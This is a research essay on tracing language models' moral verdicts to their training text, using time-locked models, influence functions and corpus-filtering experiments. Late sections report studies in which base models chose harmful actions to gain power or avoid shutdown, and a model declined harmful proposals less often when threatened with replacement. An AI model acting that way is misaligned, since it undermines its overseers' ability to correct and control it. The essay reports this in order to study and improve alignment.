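There is evidence that modern models do not imitate period prose very convincingly. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. Software trained to date prose mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. A much smaller model, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, came far closer to the real passages.

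Extra training on period prose worked better than prompting. It enabled GPT-4o-mini to fool the dating software, but not to fool people consistently. When experts had to pick the authentic passage from a set of four, they chose the real one 56% of the time and the retrained model's version 30%. Underwood and colleagues report that the experts also found attitudes hard to judge and faced questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

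The models in *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) have the same limitation. The set contains 18 models for studying moral change, a smaller and a larger one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, but none of those for earlier centuries is time-locked. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues made all 18 by further training Llama 3, Meta's modern model, on text from the century in question, and they used GPT-4 to select the conversations for post-training.

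If outputs from the ProgressGym models for the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries both condemned slavery, the models could have learned this from the modern writing in Llama's original training text. A difference between the two would be more informative, because it would show that the added historical text had changed the models. ProgressGym is therefore better suited to studying how moral views change than to testing which ones appear without modern sources.

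### Twelve moral questions for talkie and GPT-5.5

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) made the most direct moral comparison between a time-locked model and a current one in *Time Machine Experiments*. They wanted to learn whether talking to a model with a 1930 cutoff changes how people see the morality of the past. To prepare, they collected moral verdicts from that model, talkie, and from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

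The experiment used twelve questions adapted from American opinion surveys, eight from early Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey. They covered married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, interracial marriage, same-sex relations, gay teachers, women in high political office, the death penalty, euthanasia, the spanking of children, and police permits for guns.

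Each question became an unfinished sentence with no moral words, such as "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". In the first prompt, the model had to complete the sentence with a one-word judgment. The second prompt added that word to the sentence, and the model had to give a reason in at most twelve words.

Yakura and colleagues repeated this 25 times per question with each model, with some randomness in word choice. They then ruled out incoherent, empty and circular answers and picked one of the rest to represent the model, giving priority to the side the model had taken most often.

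Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve questions. For example, Talkie answered that interracial marriage was "unsuccessful" because differences of race were "hostile to harmony in marriage".

The ten-out-of-twelve result is weak evidence of how often the models would disagree on moral questions in general, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested topics. They ranked the General Social Survey questions by how far public opinion had moved since the survey first asked them, and carried forward the top question in each category. Two models could agree on 95% of all moral questions and still disagree on most of a list chosen this way.

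In 94 of 300 initial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position, so the researchers restricted its first answer to one side or the other. Some of its recorded verdicts may therefore reflect only a slight leaning.

It is also unclear how well talkie represents opinion in 1930. Gallup's polls began in 1935, so Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available result for each of the eight Gallup questions. Talkie matched the majority on five. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time. The mismatches could mean that opinion had changed by the time of the poll, or that people who wrote books and newspapers held different views from those Gallup interviewed.

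The paper is also inconsistent about which version of talkie gave the answers. One appendix says it was instruction-tuned, and therefore post-trained, while another says it had no instruction tuning. If it was the post-trained version, Claude's influence would more likely have moved its verdicts towards GPT-5.5's than away from them, so that influence would be a poor explanation for the disagreement.

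The researchers did not use talkie's modern twin for this comparison, though they recommend it for later work. GPT-5.5 has had far more training and went through OpenAI's post-training, so the company's standards may account for some of the ten disagreements. Running the same twelve questions on the two base models would take little compute and remove most of this uncertainty.

Still, a model's verdicts on contested questions most likely follow its corpus. If the two models had worked out their answers from evidence common to both periods, they would not have disagreed on so many questions. But both models may have done more than repeat prejudice, because the text of 1930 lacks later evidence as well as later verdicts. For instance, it contains few published accounts by gay people of their own lives, and talkie's stated reason for opposing interracial marriage is a factual claim that later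 experience could correct.

The comparison also leaves out acts that nearly everyone has condemned in both periods, such as torturing an animal for fun or cheating a blind customer. Researchers could test talkie and its twin on such cases, along with cases drawn at random from advice columns in old and new newspapers. They should also include control items about conventions that have changed since 1930, such as whether a man needs a hat outdoors.

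If both models condemned the cruelty and the cheating, they could still have learned those verdicts, supported or not, from text written before 1931.

### Testing whether evidence changes the verdict

A stronger test would give talkie the evidence its corpus lacked and check whether its answers change. If its answers are against interracial marriage partly because writers in its corpus claimed that such marriages fail, a reliable report that they succeed should make the answers less negative. If talkie only repeats a verdict from its corpus, the report should make little difference. No published study appears to have tried this on a time-locked model.

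To build the test, researchers could choose verdicts that talkie's answers justify with a factual claim, and write a short report that contradicts each claim without praising or blaming anyone. For interracial marriage, the report might describe a clergyman who visited a hundred such couples over ten years and found that they separated no more often than their neighbours. The facts in the report would need to be true today, so that the test did not reward a model for accepting a false claim.

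They would then measure the probability *p* that the model completes the case with "acceptable" when the only other option is "wrong". The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are a convenient scale because they don't run out of room near 0 or 1. The effect of the evidence is

log-odds after the relevant report − log-odds after an unrelated report of the same length

If *p* is 0.2 after a report about canal traffic and 0.5 after the report about marriages, the effect is ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.8), or about 1.4.

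That number would be hard to interpret without further comparisons. A third prompt could say only that a respected clergyman considers such marriages acceptable. If this statement alone raised *p* to 0.45, its effect would be about 1.2, nearly as large as the effect of the facts. Talkie might then be following any hint of approval. A fourth prompt could report that the couples separated much more often than their neighbours, which should lower *p*. These controls are especially important given the earlier finding that current models give way to pressure in either direction on moral questions.

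A base model predicts how a document will continue, and an author who reports that a hundred marriages are happy will probably go on to approve of them. Talkie's answer could therefore change because the report suggests a sympathetic author, even if the facts themselves have no effect. To separate these two influences, researchers could write a prompt in which a witness states the facts, then ask for the ruling of a judge known to be impartial. They could also add pleasant but irrelevant facts, such as that the couples kept beautiful gardens. If the gardens moved the answer toward approval as much as the low rate of separation did, the model would be responding to tone.

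Experiments could also test whether talkie responds to the quality of a moral argument. Many authors before 1931 accepted that a law should not punish a person for someone else's crime. One prompt could state that principle and show that a practice talkie accepts violates it. A matching prompt could use a fallacious argument for the same conclusion. If talkie's answers depend on the quality of the argument, the sound argument should change them more.

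### The capability gap

Talkie might fail all of these tests because it is a weak reasoner. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene, it scored 49.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. An OpenAI model from 2019 with an eighth of its parameters scored about the same. In a programming test, its only correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples in the prompt. A model this weak could fail to understand what a report on a hundred marriages shows, even if its training had not made its views on race hard to change.

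Wording also affects test results. When Luo and colleagues removed modern topics from HellaSwag and rewrote the questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. Yakura and colleagues had to reword their question on abortion because talkie took "to end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth. The reports for talkie should therefore use the language of its period.

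Researchers should also measure the probabilities talkie gives to possible answers instead of asking it for an essay. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Talkie came first among the models with published weights when they were scored on the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers, and its counterpart trained on modern text came near the bottom. But when models had to write their own answers, those trained only on old text could not compete with commercial ones.

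Non-moral questions would show whether a model can revise its answers at all. Early twentieth-century reference books often attributed beri-beri, a vitamin B1 deficiency, to a fungus. Researchers could give TypewriterLM reports of patients who recovered after a change of diet, then test whether it became less likely to give a fungus as the cause. If it didn't, its failure to revise a moral verdict would not be evidence of inherited bias. If it revised its answer about beri-beri but not about interracial marriage, given equally clear reports, bias would be a more plausible explanation.

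The modern twin can help estimate the effect of capability, but the test must be changed because this twin probably starts from the modern verdict and may have been trained on the debates that the prompts describe. A fairer comparison would use invented practices that appear in neither corpus, such as a village rule about who may draw water from a well. If both twins changed their verdicts when they were told that the rule made children ill, this would show that talkie can use evidence in a moral case.

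*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series of models with up to 4 billion parameters and monthly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. On several tests, they perform nearly as well as ordinary models of the same size. They could support a cleaner test of evidence, but their training data is nearly all modern web text, and fewer moral verdicts changed over those eleven years than over a century.

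The evidence could also be put in the training text rather than the prompt. *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests training a model on text up to a certain date, then making two copies and training one on more old text and the other on newer text. For a moral test, the second copy could be trained on thousands of later factual reports with the moral verdicts removed. Both copies would start with the same abilities and inherited views, and a model that needs many examples to learn something would be more likely to learn it this way than from a single prompt.

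Larger time-locked models should narrow the gap. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Until such a model is available, researchers could run the revision test on time-locked models of several sizes. If larger models responded more to relevant facts but no more to bare verdicts or beautiful gardens, that would suggest the smaller models failed because they lacked ability.

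## Tracing moral answers to training documents

Experiments with talkie can show that an older corpus leads to a different verdict, but not which documents caused the difference. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 passages about flogging. The model's verdict might depend on surgeons' reports, on editorials, or on sermons about mercy that never mention soldiers. Researchers use training-data attribution to estimate how the model's answer would change if they had trained it without a given document.

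The most direct way to measure how a document affects a model's moral answers is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Doing this for each of a million documents would take a million training runs, so most attribution methods estimate the effect from a single trained model.

### How influence functions work

Statisticians developed one such estimate, the influence function, in the 1970s, and researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write it as

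f(θ̂₋ᵢ) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

- θ̂ is the full list of the model's parameters after training, and θ̂₋ᵢ is the list that training would have produced without document *i*.
- *f* is a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-odds that the model calls a flogging wrong.
- *N* is the number of training documents.
- *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the training penalty on document *i*. It lists how fast that penalty would rise or fall as each parameter increased.
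- *q* is the gradient of *f*, which lists the same thing for the behaviour of interest. The ᵀ turns this list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average penalty curves around θ̂. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the push from losing a document into the distance the parameters would move.

The left side is the change that deleting the document would cause. If *f* measures condemnation and the change is negative, the document made the model more inclined to condemn.

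A toy model has one parameter, θ, which is its score for how wrong flogging is. Each of ten training documents has its own score, *y*, and the penalty on a document is ½(θ − *y*)². A surgeon's report scores 5, five other documents score 1, and four score 0. Training minimises the average penalty, so the trained value, θ̂, is the average of the documents' scores, which is 1.

To estimate how deleting the surgeon's report would change θ, let *f* be θ itself, so that *q* = 1. The gradient of the penalty on the report is 1 − 5 = −4, and *H* = 1, so the estimate is (1/10) × 1 × 1 × (−4) = −0.4. This is close to the actual change of about −0.44, since retraining on the other nine documents would lower θ from 1 to 5/9.

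For a language model with a billion parameters, *H* would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, convex loss function, which rarely happens in practice. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret influence as a measure of how the trained model responds when a sentence gets more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the result of retraining.

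Researchers also have to choose *f* carefully. If they traced only the probability of the sentence "Flogging soldiers is wrong", a document could score highly just by making the word "soldiers" more likely. Tracing the log-odds of "wrong" against "acceptable" cancels out much of this effect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested four grammatical patterns and found that this kind of contrast was essential for two of them, while tracing the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for the other two.

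### Searching for matching text

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models. Its index sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow, so software can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. Searching one model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data takes about four and a half seconds.

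The tool finds the longest runs of words in a reply that also appear in the training data. It keeps the runs whose words are least likely to occur together by chance. The number of runs it keeps is limited to 5% of the number of tokens in the reply, or at most 23 runs for a reply of 450 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how well their vocabulary matches the whole exchange.

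OLMoTrace doesn't estimate how an answer would change if a document were missing from the training data. A common phrase in the answer may appear in thousands of documents that had no noticeable effect on it, and a document that did change the answer may share no phrase with it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as support for it.

Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source highly, because every new name broke a run of matching tokens. A paraphrased editorial would probably cause the same problem.

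### Moral verdicts in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* combined a large moral test with this kind of search. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The questions came from four benchmarks. MoralExceptQA, which is about when people may break a rule, and the much larger ETHICS were originally in English. CMoralEval was originally in Chinese. The researchers translated all three into the other languages. For the fourth, UniMoral, speakers of each language had supplied their own dilemmas and judgments.

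The models' verdicts varied with language. On the benchmarks originally written in English, verdicts differed between English and Spanish on 18% of scenarios and between English and Chinese on 21%. In one scenario, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break due to overwork. The model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, rejected it in Arabic, and gave no usable answer in Hindi.

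The models' answers in English usually matched human judgments best, even when the humans had judged in their own languages. On UniMoral, the average score was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bad translation can't explain this gap, because nobody translated the UniMoral dilemmas. But the models' weaker Arabic and Hindi may explain some of it, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models hold different moral views in those languages.

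The models' reasoning looked more alike. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B rate how strongly each explanation from Qwen3.5-27B, the best-scoring model, drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall well-being, came first in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics led. An expert checked 40 of these ratings, half in English and half in Hindi, and mostly agreed with them.

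However, some of this similarity may come from the prompts, many of which specified the kind of moral theory to apply. Each benchmark used the same theory in all six languages, so a model that followed the instructions would seem to reason similarly across languages, regardless of what it had learned from its training text. Prompts that left the choice of theory open would be a better test.

To find out where the reasoning came from, the researchers traced replies from a different model, OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public. They searched that data for matches to 26,382 English replies and about 7,000 replies in other languages. Only about 3.1% of the words in the English replies appeared in a retrieved match. The share was similarly low in other languages, from 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian on UniMoral.

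The matching documents also differed by language. Among those with a web address, the document and the reply were in the same language about 97% of the time for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. *One Model, Many Morals* concludes that models can form similar moral abstractions from different training evidence, much of it specific to one language.

### What low overlap leaves open

If that conclusion were right, it would matter for the question of agreement, because similar moral reasoning would have developed without a common source. But the evidence for it is weak. The study found the similar reasoning in Qwen and the different documents in OLMo, and never established both in the same model.

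The search method also made it almost inevitable that answers in different languages would lead to different documents, because a run of Arabic words can match only text that contains those words. If OLMo-2 learned a principle from an English essay and then expressed it in Arabic, the search would miss the essay and return Arabic pages with similar phrases. This could easily have happened, since OLMo-2 learned mainly from English text.

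Older evidence suggests that text in one language can influence answers in another. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) took the ten English training passages with the most influence on each of two English prompts, then translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish. In a model with 810 million parameters, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated prompts. Their influence grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. Two prompts are a small sample, but the result shows how a multilingual model could use the same source for answers in several languages, a problem that separately trained monolingual models avoid.

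The overlap figure may also be too low. The researchers capped the density of matches at 5% and the number of times a matching phrase could occur at 10,000. These limits could leave out stock moral phrases, which are likely to be among the most common.

Even if the 3% figure is accurate, it does not rule out inherited bias, because a model can repeat an editor's view of flogging without repeating any of the editor's sentences. About 86% of the matching words were in the model's step-by-step reasoning and only about 1% were in its final decision, but the prompts asked for the decision as a single digit, which leaves almost nothing to match.

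Many of the retrieved pages also seem unlikely to have shaped a moral view. For Chinese replies, they included articles about video-game design and a restaurant's architecture. Some pages for English replies were more relevant, such as a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, an online debate about utilitarianism, and a LessWrong post about consequentialism. A model can favor the same phrases as these pages without having learned from them, but researchers could use the list to choose documents to test by removing them.

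The low overlap is good evidence that OLMo does not recite long moral passages from memory. To find out whether it learned a verdict from reports, arguments or other verdicts, researchers need a method that estimates how training documents influence its answers.

### Sorting the influential documents

Suppose two models, trained from scratch on disjoint corpora, both produce answers condemning flogging. Researchers could estimate which training passages most influenced each answer, then read and compare them.

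Researchers should start with passages instead of whole documents, because the same newspaper may contain both a report of a flogging and the editor's opinion of it. They should also use several differently worded cases, because tracing a single answer tends to favour training examples with similar wording, as *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) points out. Kowal and colleagues instead find a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a concept, then trace which training examples strengthen the activation along it. For this experiment, the concept could be wrongness.

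Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on models fine-tuned on equal parts harmless data and harmful data, such as bad medical advice. They removed the examples each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how "evil" its answers were. Tracing the concept worked better than tracing individual answers. But fine-tuning data is a tiny part of what a model learns from, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for pretraining.

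Researchers should trace moral answers to documents from both pretraining and post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models represent several distinct kinds of moral concern after pretraining, and that post-training changes this structure selectively. Starting with the base models would keep company standards from influencing the comparison.

Scoring every passage would take too long. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, ordinary influence functions needed about 19 minutes for 1,000 training examples. At that speed, scoring OLMo-2's 3.2 billion documents would take more than a century on the same hardware. Researchers could instead score every passage about flogging and a large random sample of the rest, because choosing passages by keyword alone would miss the sermons about mercy.

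Readers who don't know the influence scores would then sort the passages into bare verdicts like the editor's, arguments, and factual descriptions like the reporter's, with a separate label for mixed passages. The readers should also sort a random set of passages about flogging, because bare verdicts might top the list only because the corpus contains so many of them. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

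| Kind of passage | Random passages about flogging | Influential passages, if the models learned from evidence | Influential passages, if they inherited a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual descriptions | 40% | 65% | 15% |
| Arguments | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Bare verdicts | 50% | 15% | 80% |

If both models showed the pattern in the third column, and their influential passages came from different witnesses describing different floggings, that would favour shared evidence. If both showed the pattern in the last column, that would favour inherited bias. If one model depended on facts and the other on verdicts, they would have reached the same answer in different ways.

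The direction of each passage's influence is also informative. Reports of severe wounds from flogging should push a model that uses evidence towards "wrong", while records showing that flogging reduced desertion should push it towards "acceptable". If both kinds of passage pushed the model the same way, it might be responding only to the topic.

This design is itself biased toward bare verdicts. A passage that contains the words "flogging is wrong" directly trains the model to produce "wrong" after "flogging is", so bare verdicts may score highly even in a model that also learned from reports. To measure this effect, researchers could trace a factual answer as a control, such as that a poor diet causes beri-beri, and check whether bare statements of the cause have more influence than case reports. If they do, a high score for bare verdicts about flogging would be weaker evidence of moral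 bias.

A model may have learned the reasoning in an influential argument, or only its conclusion. If 1,000 newspapers reprinted the same editorial, deleting one copy would change almost nothing, so each copy could have a low influence score even though the editorial had a large effect overall. Researchers should group near-copies before scoring them.

### How reliable the scores are

This depends on influence scores finding the right passages. To test whether they do, Sindlinger and colleagues chose things a model could learn from identifiable sentences, such as a grammatical pattern or the capital of a country. They trained one small model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences. For the questions that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

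For one simple pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The share was only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search got 100%, and at most 35% for facts.

For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. The sentences that mentioned one may still have helped the model, since learning about Paris makes "Paris" a more likely answer. In a moral test, the equivalent would be passages that mention soldiers or whips but contain no judgment, argument or account of a flogging. Readers would need a fourth category for these passages, and it could be the largest.

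Different methods can also produce different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five kinds of task. Some methods used gradients, as influence functions do, while others compared the models' internal states, the meanings of texts or their wording. The rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on similarity of meaning.

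Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Methods of the same type could be right more than 75% of the time, but across types, only the methods based on wording and on meaning predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. Two research teams using different types of method could therefore trace the same verdict to different passages, one mostly to reports and the other mostly to editorials. Researchers should run the sorting test with at least two types of method and trust the result more if the shares are similar.

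Retraining is a more direct check. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow a model through its training steps instead of using only the final parameters, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They removed single examples from a training step, trained to the end, and compared the actual effects with the methods' estimates. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the method ranked the examples correctly, and 0 would mean it did no better than chance.

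The correlations ranged from 0.015, for a small image classifier, to 0.84, for the language model GPT-2. On GPT-2, an existing method scored between 0.37 and 0.48, and a new one that accounted for the actual training algorithm scored between 0.73 and 0.84. On a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, the new method scored between 0.28 and 0.67, depending on the size of the training steps. A ranking with a correlation of 0.28 would be a poor guide to individual documents, though it might still reveal differences between large groups of them.

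### Learning a verdict from related cases

Influence functions seem more useful for finding large groups of relevant text than for finding single sources. Dai and colleagues used them this way to study how models learn grammar from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing it. For example, a model should prefer "themselves" to "itself" in a sentence about patients, even when a long clause separates the subject from the pronoun. A sentence about television personalities who "portray themselves" lacks that clause but still shows that a plural subject goes with "themselves".

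For each of 15 patterns, they ranked the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus by their influence on the model's preference for correct grammar. They used hand-written rules to filter out sentences that contained the pattern itself, then took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained the model without these sentences and, for comparison, retrained it without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

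Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern in all five models tested, by an extra 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It also lowered accuracy more than deleting sentences that merely shared vocabulary with the test. Deleting the indirect evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. Dai and colleagues did not use the test sentences to calculate influence, so the method was not simply finding text that resembled the test.

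The same procedure could test whether a model learned its verdict on flogging from related cases. Researchers would filter out every passage that mentions flogging, then rank the rest by influence on the model's verdict. The most influential passages might include accounts of sailors beaten at sea, arguments that punishment should fit the crime, and sermons against cruelty. Researchers would then retrain the model without these passages and compare it with one retrained without a matched random set. If the first model's condemnation of flogging weakened much more than the second's, while its verdict on theft stayed the same, the original model had probably learned about flogging partly from related cases.

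A model can learn prejudice as well as evidence from passages about related cases. It might excuse flogging because many passages on other subjects describe common soldiers as brutes who understand only force. Researchers should therefore sort the indirect passages, like the direct ones, into verdicts, arguments and factual descriptions, and retrain the model without each kind in turn. Suppose deleting accounts of beaten sailors weakened the model's condemnation of flogging more than deleting an equal amount of text that condemns cruelty without arguments or facts. That would be fairly strong evidence that the model had learned from facts about harm.

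The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their method, and the study took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Each model had only 67 million parameters, which is probably too few to follow a moral case. With models as large as talkie, researchers might have enough computing power to run this test for only one or two verdicts.

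## Removing moral text and varying post-training

Researchers can check the estimates from influence functions with an ablation. To tell moral evidence from inherited bias, they would need to remove facts and moral verdicts separately. Cruelty to animals is a good subject for this because people have written a lot of both.

Suppose a nineteenth-century newspaper reports that a carter beat a horse that had fallen on an icy hill. The horse had been hauling coal since dawn, the whip cut its flank, and it kept trying to stand on a broken leg. A letter to the editor argues that a horse feels pain much as a child does, and that beating it can't mend its leg. The editorial simply calls the carter a disgrace.

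Researchers could make five versions of a corpus by editing every passage about the treatment of animals. No published study appears to have done this, so the design and its predictions are a proposal.

| Version of the corpus | What remains of the carter's story | If models learned from evidence | If models inherited a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and verdicts | Report, letter and editorial | Both models condemn cruelty | Both models condemn cruelty |
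| Facts only | Report and letter | Both still condemn it | Condemnation and agreement weaken |
| Verdicts only | Editorial | Condemnation and agreement weaken | Both still condemn it |
| Neither | Nothing | Only a view inferred from other subjects | Only a view inferred from other subjects |
| Facts with reversed verdicts | Report, letter, and an editorial praising the carter | Both still condemn it | Both approve of it |

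The table refers to two models because researchers would measure agreement by training a pair of models for each version, on corpora that share no text. They would test each pair on new cases, such as a boy who pours hot water over a stray dog.

The edits should remove verdicts about animals but leave verdicts about theft or cruelty to people. A list of the horse's injuries implies that the beating was wrong only if the reader accepts a principle such as "it is wrong to cause pain for no good reason". A model could learn this principle from text about people and then apply it to the horse. If the letter ended with "so the carter did wrong", the facts-only version would drop that conclusion but keep the premises.

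Researchers could score each model by the log-odds that it calls a new case of cruelty "wrong" and not "acceptable". With invented figures, the average scores for the first four versions might be:

| | Verdicts kept | Verdicts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts kept | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Facts removed | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Keeping the facts raises the score by 1.8 when the verdicts are also kept (3.0 − 1.2) and by 2.0 when they are removed (2.4 − 0.4), an average of 1.9. Keeping the verdicts raises it by an average of 0.7, so these models would have learned mostly from facts and arguments.

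The averages can mislead if either kind of text is enough by itself to produce a high score. For example, the scores might be 3.0 with both, 2.9 with facts only, 2.8 with verdicts only and 0.4 with neither. The design therefore also includes reversed verdicts.

### Adding facts and adding verdicts

Northen and Wang (2026) came closest to the facts-only version in *Teach reality, not ethics*, although they added facts to existing models without removing any verdicts. They collected research on how people and ecosystems depend on each other, for example through pollination and fisheries, and had a language model rewrite 934 cases as prose about practical decisions. The text also covered irreversible losses and how AI benefits from living things. They wanted it to teach these dependencies as facts, without telling a model to value nature.

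After training on this text, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found an option that left every party unharmed in 33 of 40 scenarios, up from 22 before the training. Each scenario also offered a tempting alternative. Another copy of the model, trained on text of the same length and style but without the ecology, found the harmless option in only 17. This was a single training run on one model, but the control makes it unlikely that extra training on careful prose alone caused the improvement.

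In a second test, a larger Qwen model played an analyst reviewing 27 development proposals that would do serious ecological harm. Without pressure, the original model declined them 99% of the time, so it did not need the ecological text to recognise the harm. When threatened with replacement for missing its lending target, it declined only 16% of the time, while the copy trained on that text declined 72% of the time. The facts in the text may have helped the model act under pressure on a judgment it had already learned. But the test included no copy trained on other text, so any additional training might have had the same effect.

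Values also shaped the added text. Northen and Wang chose which dependencies to describe and excluded any document that presented human hardship as a good outcome, and a selection of true facts can favour a verdict without stating it.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added moral commentary to otherwise unchanged documents instead of removing moral text. They trained models with 3 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens, and in about 10% of the documents they inserted a short first-person reflection on the preceding text. A language model wrote these reflections from a list of principles, and the reflections made up only about half a percent of the training text.

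All the models then received the same post-training. On dilemmas unlike anything in the added text, the models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The ordinary model ranked learning and creativity highest, as did a model that learned nothing from the harmful documents and one trained on the reflections only near the end of pretraining. Commentary can therefore change a model's values even when the underlying documents stay the same. But a reflection can contain a reason as well as a verdict, so the experiment did not test verdicts alone. The benefit shrank when post-training used ordinary replies, which did not match the voice of the reflections.

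These two studies make it likely that both kinds of text can affect moral answers. Because neither varied facts and verdicts together, they can't show which matters more.

### Filtering text about AI

In the most thorough filtering experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested what models learn from stories and articles about AI. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI using a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

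The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it choices between a safe action and a harmful one that would help it gain power or avoid shutdown. This table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action:

| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Questions that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
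| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI had a clear effect, but adding good examples had a much larger one. The filter removed factual reports, arguments, fiction and opinions about AI together, which is like going straight from the first version of the animal corpus to the fourth. The good examples also mixed verdicts with evidence, since they described what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative.

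Some of these effects changed after post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra bad examples now also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training when the model has seen more of it.

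*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar reversal. Adding text from the forum 4chan to pretraining made base models more toxic, but once the researchers steered models away from toxicity, those trained on 4chan were less toxic than those trained without it. Deleting every defence of cruelty to animals could likewise leave a model less able to recognise such a defence. Researchers should therefore test every version of the animal corpus both before and after post-training.

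The amount of computing required is another obstacle. Training each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so ten models of that size would take about 200,000. Continuing to train an existing model on edited text would take much less computing, but that model would already have learned the verdicts the researchers wanted to remove.

### Why moral judgments are hard to remove

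Even with enough computing power, researchers would struggle to delete moral verdicts from the training text. They could easily find a sentence such as "The carter is a disgrace", but a children's story in which a boy torments a cat and ends up friendless is harder to deal with, because the condemnation is in the plot and not in any sentence they could delete.

Single words carry judgments too. "The carter thrashed the horse" and "the carter corrected the horse" could describe the same blows. Models learn such connotations very early. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model through the start of pretraining, using simple classifiers that read its activations. After 1,000 steps, a classifier could separate sentences that differed in one loaded word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted". Classifiers could detect moral meaning that depended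 on how several words combined only after about 5,000 steps.

Documents can also promote a value by treating it as normal. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a Llama model on synthetic reports that presented animal welfare as something competent institutions consider and linked it to good results, without any instruction to care about animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a copy trained on questions with compassionate answers. This shows that text with no explicit moral instruction can have a large effect, but not that reports are the better format, because the first model was trained on far more relevant text.

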